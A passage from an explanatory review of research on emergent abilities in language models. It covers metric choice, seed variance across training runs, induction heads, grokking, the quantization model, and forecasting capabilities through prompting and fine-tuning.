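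A deeper problem with this test is that the Brier score, like the loss, can improve while a model learns nothing about the answers. This also made the falling loss on such tasks hard to interpret. In the earlier example of two models that are each right half the time, the overconfident one (0.99 or 0.01 for the right option) has an average Brier score of 0.49, and the more cautious one (0.6 or 0.4) has 0.26. A model that gave every option 0.5 would do better than either, with 0.25. The Brier score also doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a jump on MMLU even with this score, and Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs still split into successes and failures under a continuous metric.

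Wei and colleagues still found jumps on writing tasks when they used BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues have a better answer to these jumps, which is that a metric can give partial credit without giving it in proportion to the number of correct words. BLEU measures the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, then takes their geometric mean. If each word is right independently with probability $p$, the proportions are about $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and $p^4$, and their geometric mean is $p^{2.5}$. Very short answers can score even lower, and a perfect three-word answer can get zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that both BLEU and a version of ROUGE respond sharply to small changes in the error rate. They did not simulate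 BLEURT, so their simulations don't account for the jumps measured with it.

Re-scoring cannot explain the bends that Wei and colleagues found in the loss itself, because loss has no pass mark that could produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation assumes that loss changes smoothly as models grow, so it does not cover those tasks. They allow for such cases, citing a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that scaling curves can change slope at certain model sizes. They say that some abilities may really appear abruptly, while the metric causes the jumps in others.

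### Smooth in hindsight

Even if a better metric turns a jump into a smooth curve, it may still have been impossible to predict when the exact-match score would rise. Wei objected in 2023 that a smooth substitute would matter a great deal if it predicted the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Readers discussing Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on an online forum argued that smoothness under some metric proves little, because a suitable scale can straighten almost any curve or bend any straight one. That slightly overstates the case, since edit distance and the Brier score are established metrics that nobody invented to make these curves look smooth. But sceptics of emergence still have to show that someone could have used the smooth curve to predict the sharp one.

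Someone could probably have predicted the largest GPT-3 model's score on three-digit addition from the scores of smaller ones. If exact match equals $e^{-L\ell}$ and the loss follows a power law, then the negative logarithm of the exact-match score also follows a power law, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3 scored 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, so the negative logarithms are 4.61 and 2.53. Extending the power law through these two points to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, or a score of 79%. The actual score was 80%.

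The agreement is partly luck, because the published scores are rounded and the prediction could lie anywhere between about 68% and 88%. The prediction also requires scores above zero from at least two smaller models, so it could not have been calculated from the flat part of the curve alone. In practice, the test needs enough resolution to detect those scores.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates more finely without adding questions. They had each model attempt every question until one or two attempts passed, up to a limit of 100,000. If it took $K$ attempts to get $r$ passes, they estimated the success rate as $r/K$. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and their success rates rose steadily with size. The method does not suit multiple-choice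 questions, where lucky guesses hide such small differences.

Hu and colleagues then trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their best prediction was on a set of programming problems, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. On guessing films from emoji, one of the BIG-bench tasks with a reported jump, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. These are good predictions for such low scores, but the models were tiny even by 2023 standards, and predicting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is easier than predicting one from 0.3% to 80%.

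The same experiments count against $p^L$ as a complete explanation. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task improves according to its own power law, progress on the whole task can keep to a power law or fall behind it as models grow, because the hardest step comes to dominate, but it can't speed up. They tested eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to learn deliberately odd patterns from examples, and progress sped up on five of them. On the other three, the smallest models failed so often that there was too little data to tell. Each task had only 20 questions, so the finding needs repeating. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as the network grows, but they describe their evidence for this as superficial.

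### When only a complete answer counts

Exact match may also be the right metric. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. Brando Miranda, Schaeffer's co-author, took the opposite view in a 2024 interview. He said that schools give marks for working, and that nobody concludes from one forgotten carry that a pupil can't do mathematics.

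The two sides are discussing different uses of a score. Partial credit better indicates what a model has learned and how soon it may succeed, while full marks better indicate what someone can do with the model today. Havlík similarly concludes that the dispute concerns both what a metric shows about mastery of the task and the metric's mathematical form.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops this in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He imagines an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Measuring the height shows her steady progress, but if she has to clear the hurdle, the sudden change is real. He thinks many practical tasks are like this, especially reasoning tasks, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

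Barak accepts the mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues and uses it for his own argument. If a task requires many steps to go right, $p^L$ is a reason to expect sudden success. Predicting that success requires knowing the steps and measuring each one, and people often can't identify the steps until somebody has solved the task. Even with a perfect forecast of the next model's loss, a developer may therefore not know which new tasks the model will manage.

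Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. For a dangerous ability, the number of attempts also matters. Suppose an attack on a computer system needs ten steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, so about 3% of attempts succeed. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without being caught has a 94% chance of at least one success. If a single failure raises the alarm, the chance is only about 3%. Recording the 3% success rate lets a tester estimate the risk in both cases. If the tester instead records "unable" after 20 failed attempts, they miss an ability that an attacker with many attempts could use.

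### What the paper establishes

Schaeffer and colleagues show with GPT-3's arithmetic that a score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. Anyone who claims a sudden change now has to rule out the metric as the cause first. They have not shown the same for every reported jump. They had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they could not re-score the answers behind the best-known multiple-choice jumps, on MMLU and Word in Context.

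Schaeffer and colleagues worded their claim more carefully over time. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that emergent abilities are "created by the researcher's chosen metrics". In the conference version, they wrote that the choice of metric can explain the observations without fundamental changes in the models, and that nothing in the paper means language models cannot have emergent abilities.

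Schaeffer went further in public. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, he says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Some commentators have drawn policy conclusions from the same idea. The experiments do not support so broad a claim. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored results from existing models on tasks that other people had already identified. They did not use small models to forecast a larger, untested one. Re-scoring also requires existing answers, so it gives no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

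## Repeated training runs and what changes inside the model

Re-scoring cannot show whether a second model of the same size, trained on the same text, would have given the same answers. Most of the curves from 2022 rest on one training run per size because large runs are so expensive. The starting weights and the order of the training text are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two groups of researchers have since compared many small models that differ only in their seeds, and found that some acquired an ability that others of the same size did not.

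### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In the first, the model receives two numbers and counts from one to the other. In the second, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer from the last digit to the first, using markers that show which digits belong together. They tested whether the models could handle longer problems than any in training, with counts of 60 numbers after training on at most 30, and sums with 40 digits after training on at most 35. They used 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition.

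At many sizes the scores fell into two separate clusters, one low and one high. To see how this affects an ordinary scaling curve, the researchers followed each seed number across sizes and calculated two BIG-bench metrics, breakthroughness and linearity. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the most sudden curve and seed 205 the steadiest, although both used the same data and settings. These are the extremes among 250 seeds, so a typical curve would be less striking. The starting weights that seed 93 gives a small network are also unrelated to those it gives a larger one, so each curve is in effect a series of separate draws. The same is true when a developer trains one model at each size.

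Suppose a training run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 90%, and the chance of success rises gradually with model size. If only one model is trained at each size, the score can jump from 0% to 90% between one size and the next.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 32% | 0% |
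| 4 | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A team that trains one model per size will see only scores of 0% and 90%, not the gradual rise in the average. It has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump, but in about half of those cases the jump will not fall between the second and third sizes. It has a 25% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded, and a 4% chance of seeing no change at all. Training models at intermediate sizes, the usual way to fill gaps in a curve, would only add more of the same two scores. To see the gradual rise, the team has to repeat the training at each size.

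On addition, the most common score jumped as the models grew, while the average over all seeds rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

The exception was that no model with fewer than three layers (the successive stages in which a transformer processes text) could add numbers longer than those in its training. Some three-layer runs did very well. Similarly, one-layer models of every width failed at counting beyond the lengths they had trained on, although they were nearly perfect within those lengths. Zhao and colleagues call this lower limit on size the minimum capacity for the task. When each size is trained only once, the jump in performance can appear well above that limit, so a failed run is weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the task. If each run has a 10% chance of success, three runs will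 all fail 73% of the time.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. Accuracy among successful runs rose steadily with width, and the average fell only because a larger share of runs failed.

### Two clusters without a pass mark

Exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also scored the models by their loss. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, because errors are rare and an average over every token would hide them, and then averaged these losses over all answers. The two clusters remained, but this measure lets one bad token decide the score for an answer, much as exact match does. Their experiment on MMLU is a better test because it uses ordinary loss.

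Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for some runs with the larger model.

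When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored at about the level of guessing or better. The larger model reached that level in every run at 10%.

A model that scores near zero does worse than guessing because it is not choosing one of the options. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format, and many of the "successful" models were still guessing.

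The split also appeared in the loss. For the smaller model at 10%, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. If the results really had a single peak, a departure this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Among the weakest models, the loss revealed clusters that did not show up in accuracy, although by Schaeffer and colleagues' argument a continuous metric should have removed them. But the training loss formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that number could not have told which runs had learned the format.

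In another experiment, the two clusters corresponded to two rules of grammar. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and only the other sentences contained evidence of which was right. When 10% of those sentences supported the correct rule, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, but individual seeds scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%.

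Larger networks applied one rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. When 90% of the hints favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule reliably. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. All of these models could do equally well on questions like those in their training, so a developer would have to test them on different sentences to find out which rule they had learned.

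### When a skill appears during training

The counting and addition experiments compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at when skills appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI that comes with checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

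In one test, the model had to repeat a sequence. The prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, a 9, which the model had to supply. The skill counted as present once 9 was the model's most probable next token. All ten models with 160 million parameters had the skill by the end of training, as did all ten with 410 million. Some of the smaller models never acquired it. Models of the same size acquired it at different points in training depending on the seed, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

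Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Pythia models train on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the 1,000 steps between checkpoints cover about two billion, or 0.7% of the run. The change could still be gradual within that interval. A plot of probability also hides early progress: if the loss on the right answer falls from 10 to 5, its probability rises only from about 0.005% to 0.7%. The plots are good evidence that the final rise was fast, but weaker evidence that the model wasn't improving before it.

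Baherwani and colleagues found the same behaviour in three other skills: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out whether a sentence should end with "John" or "Mary". At about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, models trained from most seeds often lacked the last skill.

The main analysis used one prompt per skill because different examples of the same skill became solvable at different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions might therefore rise steadily during training even if the model goes suddenly from wrong to right on each question.

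### Attention patterns and the copying test

The sudden improvements coincided with changes in the models' attention patterns. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads. When the network processes a token, each head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head that puts most of its weight on "sat" helps the model predict that "sat" comes next. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would average information from all the tokens, and "sat" would contribute little to the result.

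In the repetition task, two attention heads changed from nearly even weights to sharp patterns at about the time the skill appeared. One concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied, and the task requires both patterns.

To find out whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied them backwards in time:

1. They took the first checkpoint that had the skill and the one just before it.
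2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint but forced one head to use its later pattern. Everything else in the earlier model stayed as it was.
4. They repeated this for each head, picked out the 16 that most increased the probability of the right answer, and then copied several of their patterns at once.

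Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one enabled it to do the task. This closed most of the performance gap between the two, and copying the patterns of more heads closed more of it. The earlier model must already have had most of the other abilities the task required, such as passing on a token once a head had picked it out.

This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but the procedure favours a large effect. The researchers chose the heads with the same prompt they then used to measure the improvement, and the two checkpoints were adjacent. Still, the choice of heads was not arbitrary: in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for randomly chosen sets. The method requires a later checkpoint that already has the skill, so a developer cannot use it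 to discover an ability in advance.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to investigate why the patterns are hard to learn. In one, the model was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. This is easy for a model that attends to the right three bits, but there are 560 ways to choose three from 16. Attending to only two of the right bits doesn't help, because the third can still change the answer, so training has little to build on until the model attends to all three.

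The loss stayed flat for long periods, broken by sudden drops. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads settled on the bits needed for a single output. Different seeds learned the outputs in a different order. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right bits, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, models without the nudge made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, while models with it mastered the task in under 1,000. Longer inputs also made patterns harder to find.

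Networks with more attention heads learned better, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to find a useful pattern. If each head had a 2% chance of finding one during some stretch of training, a network with eight heads would have a 15% chance of success, and one with 32 heads would have a 48% chance. This would explain why the chance of learning a skill rises gradually with size even though the skill appears suddenly within each run. This is still a hypothesis, and in ordinary language, unlike in these puzzles, a partly right attention pattern often improves a prediction a little.

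### Induction heads and grokking

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied 34 transformers during training and saw attention heads called induction heads form suddenly. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. It normally needs another head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each one, so a standard one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head.

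In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using long passages of text. The loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than the loss on the 50th before this window, and about 0.4 lower afterwards. The overall training loss curve also had a visible bump.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that even a single layer could form induction heads. With this change, one-layer models learned to use long passages, and deeper models did so earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, they had only correlations, from as few as 15 points in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, adds that removing a head from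 a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives clearer evidence in a simplified network. The paper reduces training to 19 quantities, and the three that make up an induction head account for the drop in loss.

Induction heads appear suddenly during training but aren't an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, because models of very different sizes gain about the same amount from them. A sharp change during training does not imply a sharp difference between small and large models.

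Their arrival is also fairly predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates needed:

$$U = e^{13.5} B^{-0.47} C^{-0.59},$$

where $B$ is the number of text passages per update and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling the length of the passages, for example, cuts the number of updates by about a third. In the six set-ups that the researchers repeated with three seeds, the moment of arrival typically varied by only 2% to 16%. The timing of the Pythia skills was much less regular. One possible reason is that repetition is so common in text that training rewards an induction head constantly, while rarer skills depend more on luck.

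Another early example of sudden learning is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. They gave it half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. It was nearly perfect on the training problems within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the others until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level. At their usual batch size, almost a million steps is about 100,000 passes through the 4,656 training problems.

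The network stayed the same size throughout, so size cannot explain this change. The amount of data mattered a lot. On a related task, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the possible problems, removing a further 1% raised the typical learning time by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, scores on new problems tended to rise along with scores on the training problems.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that had learned modular addition and found that they turned each sum into a rotation around a circle. Knowing this method, the researchers could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. It had developed gradually while the test score stayed low, and the score rose after training had also removed the parts of the network that merely memorised answers. This is the same pattern of smooth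 progress behind a sudden score, measured inside the network. But the researchers found the measure by studying a network that had already succeeded, so as a warning it has the same weakness as the copying test.

It is uncertain how far grokking applies to language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks, so it depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps in Pythia, where the training loss itself drops. In grokking, the model has already mastered its training data when it starts to succeed on new data.

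### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) offers a possible explanation for why models' overall loss falls smoothly with scale even if they learn skills suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, that each piece is either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

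Number the pieces from most to least useful, and suppose that the $k$-th one helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, where

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to one, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness declines. Let the loss on the relevant predictions be $b$ before the model learns a piece and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ pieces then has an average loss of

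$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law. Each step in the sum is a jump, but the steps are so small and numerous that the total looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia models. With that value, the 1,000th piece would matter for about one prediction in 22,000. If learning it cut the loss on those predictions from 5 to 1, the average loss would fall by only 0.0002. The model could gain a useful skill without the developer noticing anything unusual in the training curve. Olsson and colleagues likewise note that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve, and that the bump from induction heads is visible only because they affect so many predictions.

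The model works well on an artificial problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on a mix of 500 subtasks, some common and some rare. In each subtask, the network had to say whether three chosen bits contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell as a smooth power law.

The evidence from real language is mixed. Across seven sizes of Pythia, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge, though they say their "riskiest" assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete pieces. They also grouped 10,000 correct predictions from a small model by the parameters involved, to estimate how quickly usefulness declines from one skill to the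 next. The estimated exponent was −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. Because the uncertainty is at least 0.2, this result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

Later papers revise the details. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills but suggests, based on its model, that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original version usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still draws on the idea to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much fresh text is available.

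Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that their sharp curves might reflect chance in single runs and that checking this would require several seeds per size. The ten seeds of each Pythia model partly provide that check. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments included one skill that Michaud's group had identified, continuing a numbered list. It appeared suddenly within a run but at different times in different runs, so an average over many seeds would rise gradually even though each model had made a real jump.

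### Whether the largest models behave the same way

The models trained with hundreds of seeds are tiny, and their tasks are artificial. The skills studied in Pythia are elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The MMLU experiment used real language models, but all the runs at a given size started with the same pretrained weights in most of the network and relearned something the original model could already do. Full training runs might differ from one another more or less than these did.

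Results from somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. Perplexity and scores on HellaSwag, a common benchmark, were fairly stable. At three billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, though scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. An average over many tests can hide a large difference on one of them, and three runs are too few to show whether scores fall into two clusters. Even the larger models are less than a fiftieth of the size of GPT-3.

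Chance would matter as much in a frontier model only for an ability near the limit of what the model can learn. All ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models learned to repeat a sequence, and all 80 of the smaller Qwen models learned the answer format once they had enough examples. An ability that often helps predict ordinary text, such as basic programming, should appear in every frontier run. The seed could matter for an ability that is useful less often, or for one that combines several skills the model may not learn. If a task requires five skills and the model has an independent 80% chance of learning each, it has a 33% chance of learning all five. But if there are many ways to do the task, a missing skill matters less and improvement may be gradual.

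The differences between runs would also have to persist through post-training, which may teach a skill that a model happened not to learn in pretraining. Post-training is less likely to remove differences in abilities that the developer isn't trying to teach or doesn't know to test for.

Outsiders can't check any of this on frontier models, and a developer is unlikely to train its largest model ten times. It can more easily repeat smaller runs and test the large model often during training. If skills appear as abruptly in the large model as in Pythia, an ability absent at one checkpoint could be present after another 0.7% of the run. A developer that decided whether to continue based on a single test halfway through could easily miss it.

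## Prompting and fine-tuning experiments

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have it but not show it with the prompts used. Testing more often during training doesn't settle which is true, because every checkpoint gets the same prompts. Researchers therefore try elicitation, which means prompting, fine-tuning or adding tools to bring out what a model can already do.

The wording of a prompt still affects how well recent models perform. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 benchmark problems when given only the question. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 96.4%, reducing errors from 79 to 48. A more elaborate prompt had worked better than the step-by-step one on the older GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 it did no better than the question alone. Testers may therefore underestimate a new model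 if they reuse the prompt that worked best on the previous one.

### Removing the examples

Most of the jumps in ability reported in 2022 came from few-shot prompts, which include solved examples. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the jumps would remain without those examples. They ran over 1,000 experiments, which according to Berti and colleagues covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). The paper's 2023 preprint reports 18 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters.

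Solved examples show a model what the tester wants. Instruction tuning, post-training on requests paired with good responses, teaches it to answer requests in general. Lu and colleagues removed both aids by giving base models only the question. These models scored only slightly better than guessing on every task except Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a discussion of the preprint on the forum LessWrong, adds that 14 of the tasks had previously counted as emergent and only two still did. Lu and colleagues conclude that the claimed abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt.

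Instruction-tuned models pose a problem for this theory because they solve many tasks without any examples. Lu and colleagues propose that these models use in-context learning indirectly, so that a model asked for 920214 × 2939 behaves as if it had first seen several solved multiplications. They don't claim that the model actually constructs these examples, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

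To test the idea, Lu and colleagues compared Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, with a GPT model that had no instruction tuning. They gave Flan-T5 only the question, but gave the GPT model examples as well. The two models solved many of the same tasks, which Lu and colleagues consider unlikely if each had developed its own ability to reason. This is weak evidence, because two models that work quite differently would both solve the easier tasks.

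In a larger follow-up study, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of the same researchers (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their scores correlated significantly with those of the corresponding base models when the base models were given examples. They infer that pretraining data limits both kinds of model, and cite earlier work in which instruction-tuned models did poorly on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9. The correlation shows that both kinds of model do poorly on the same tasks, but it doesn't rule out that further training could get a model past the limit.

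### Absent, rare or partly there

A base model may respond to a bare question with another question or with nonsense, even if it could work out the answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deliberately gave base models no examples and saw many such responses. But when they collected many answers to each question, some were right, even on difficult competition problems. They also checked the reasoning by hand on 25 of the hardest problems the base model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model got each of these right less than 5% of the time, but 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning.

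These models are newer than the ones Lu and colleagues tested, and their pretraining text may have included many worked solutions, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-3 had hidden abilities. It does show that a few bare questions aren't enough to tell whether a base model lacks an ability or just rarely shows it.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked inside the network for the ability to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and trained only the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and a simple output stage that picked out the answer. They compared this with training every parameter, and with the same procedure on a network whose frozen layers were still random.

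The score measures how well the chosen words overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 100. The smallest network scored 24 with random layers, 36 with frozen pretrained layers and 45 after full fine-tuning. The largest, with about 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, scored 26, 45 and 66 in the same three conditions. Pretraining supplied between 47% and 60% of the total gain, and fine-tuning supplied the rest. These networks are tiny, and retraining the embeddings may account for part of the middle score, but the results show that a capability can be partly missing and partly hidden.

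### What Lu and colleagues concluded about safety

Lu and colleagues conclude that developers can deploy these models "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities", and that the results remove the prospect of an existential threat. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) says that language models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". In it, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, calls regulation based on perceived existential threats premature, though he accepts that people can misuse the models for fake news and fraud. His co-author Iryna Gurevych adds that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

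The paper's argument addresses the fear that a model will plan and act in ways its prompt didn't ask for. It gives little reassurance about misuse, because a malicious user can put examples in the prompt or use a model that no longer needs them. A commenter on LessWrong thought the paper, if correct, made matters more worrying, because if prompting accounts for most known abilities, better prompts may draw much more out of existing models.

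One of the researchers replied that in-context learning grows predictably with scale, so it does not imply that unknowable abilities such as deception will appear. But steady growth in learning from examples doesn't tell a developer which tasks a model will be able to do. On the official Word in Context test, for example, GPT-3 stayed near chance even with examples in the prompt, while the largest PaLM model scored above chance. In-context learning may explain how a model does a task, but it doesn't predict when a model will first manage it.

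The University of Bath also said that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Lu and colleagues could not test GPT-4, because OpenAI had not made its base version available, but they expected their findings to hold for it. Berti and colleagues think later models call the findings into question, and cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions, higher than human experts. The university's prediction was wrong about what the next models would be able to do, but OpenAI trained o3 to reason, so its score doesn't refute the narrower claim that size alone is not enough for complex reasoning.

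### Fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

If a model fails a task when prompted but succeeds after a little fine-tuning, the ability may be close to emerging. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They tested checkpoints from each training run of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well.

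On each task, scores stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain point and then rose. After fine-tuning, the curve had the same shape but began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data moved the point further. They described the curve as

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score of a model that can't do the task, $A$ is the steepness of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. They then let $E$ depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

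$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

To make a forecast, they worked in four steps:

1. They took 3-billion-parameter checkpoints that scored at or near chance with ordinary few-shot prompts.
2. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on random subsets of each task's training data, often only a few hundred examples.
3. They fitted all the constants to the resulting scores at once.
4. They set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off $E$, the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

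Suppose that $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.7$, which are invented numbers, and that the logarithms are natural. The rise begins at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.01 with 500. Extending the formula down to five examples gives 1.78. A model with a loss of 2.0 would still fail with five examples in its prompt, but researchers could use the fine-tuned results to calculate how much further its loss had to fall.

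Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which do succeed at the tasks. They then left out the better 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early a forecast could work.

| Task | What the model has to do | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
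| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions that need common sense | 1.9 times |

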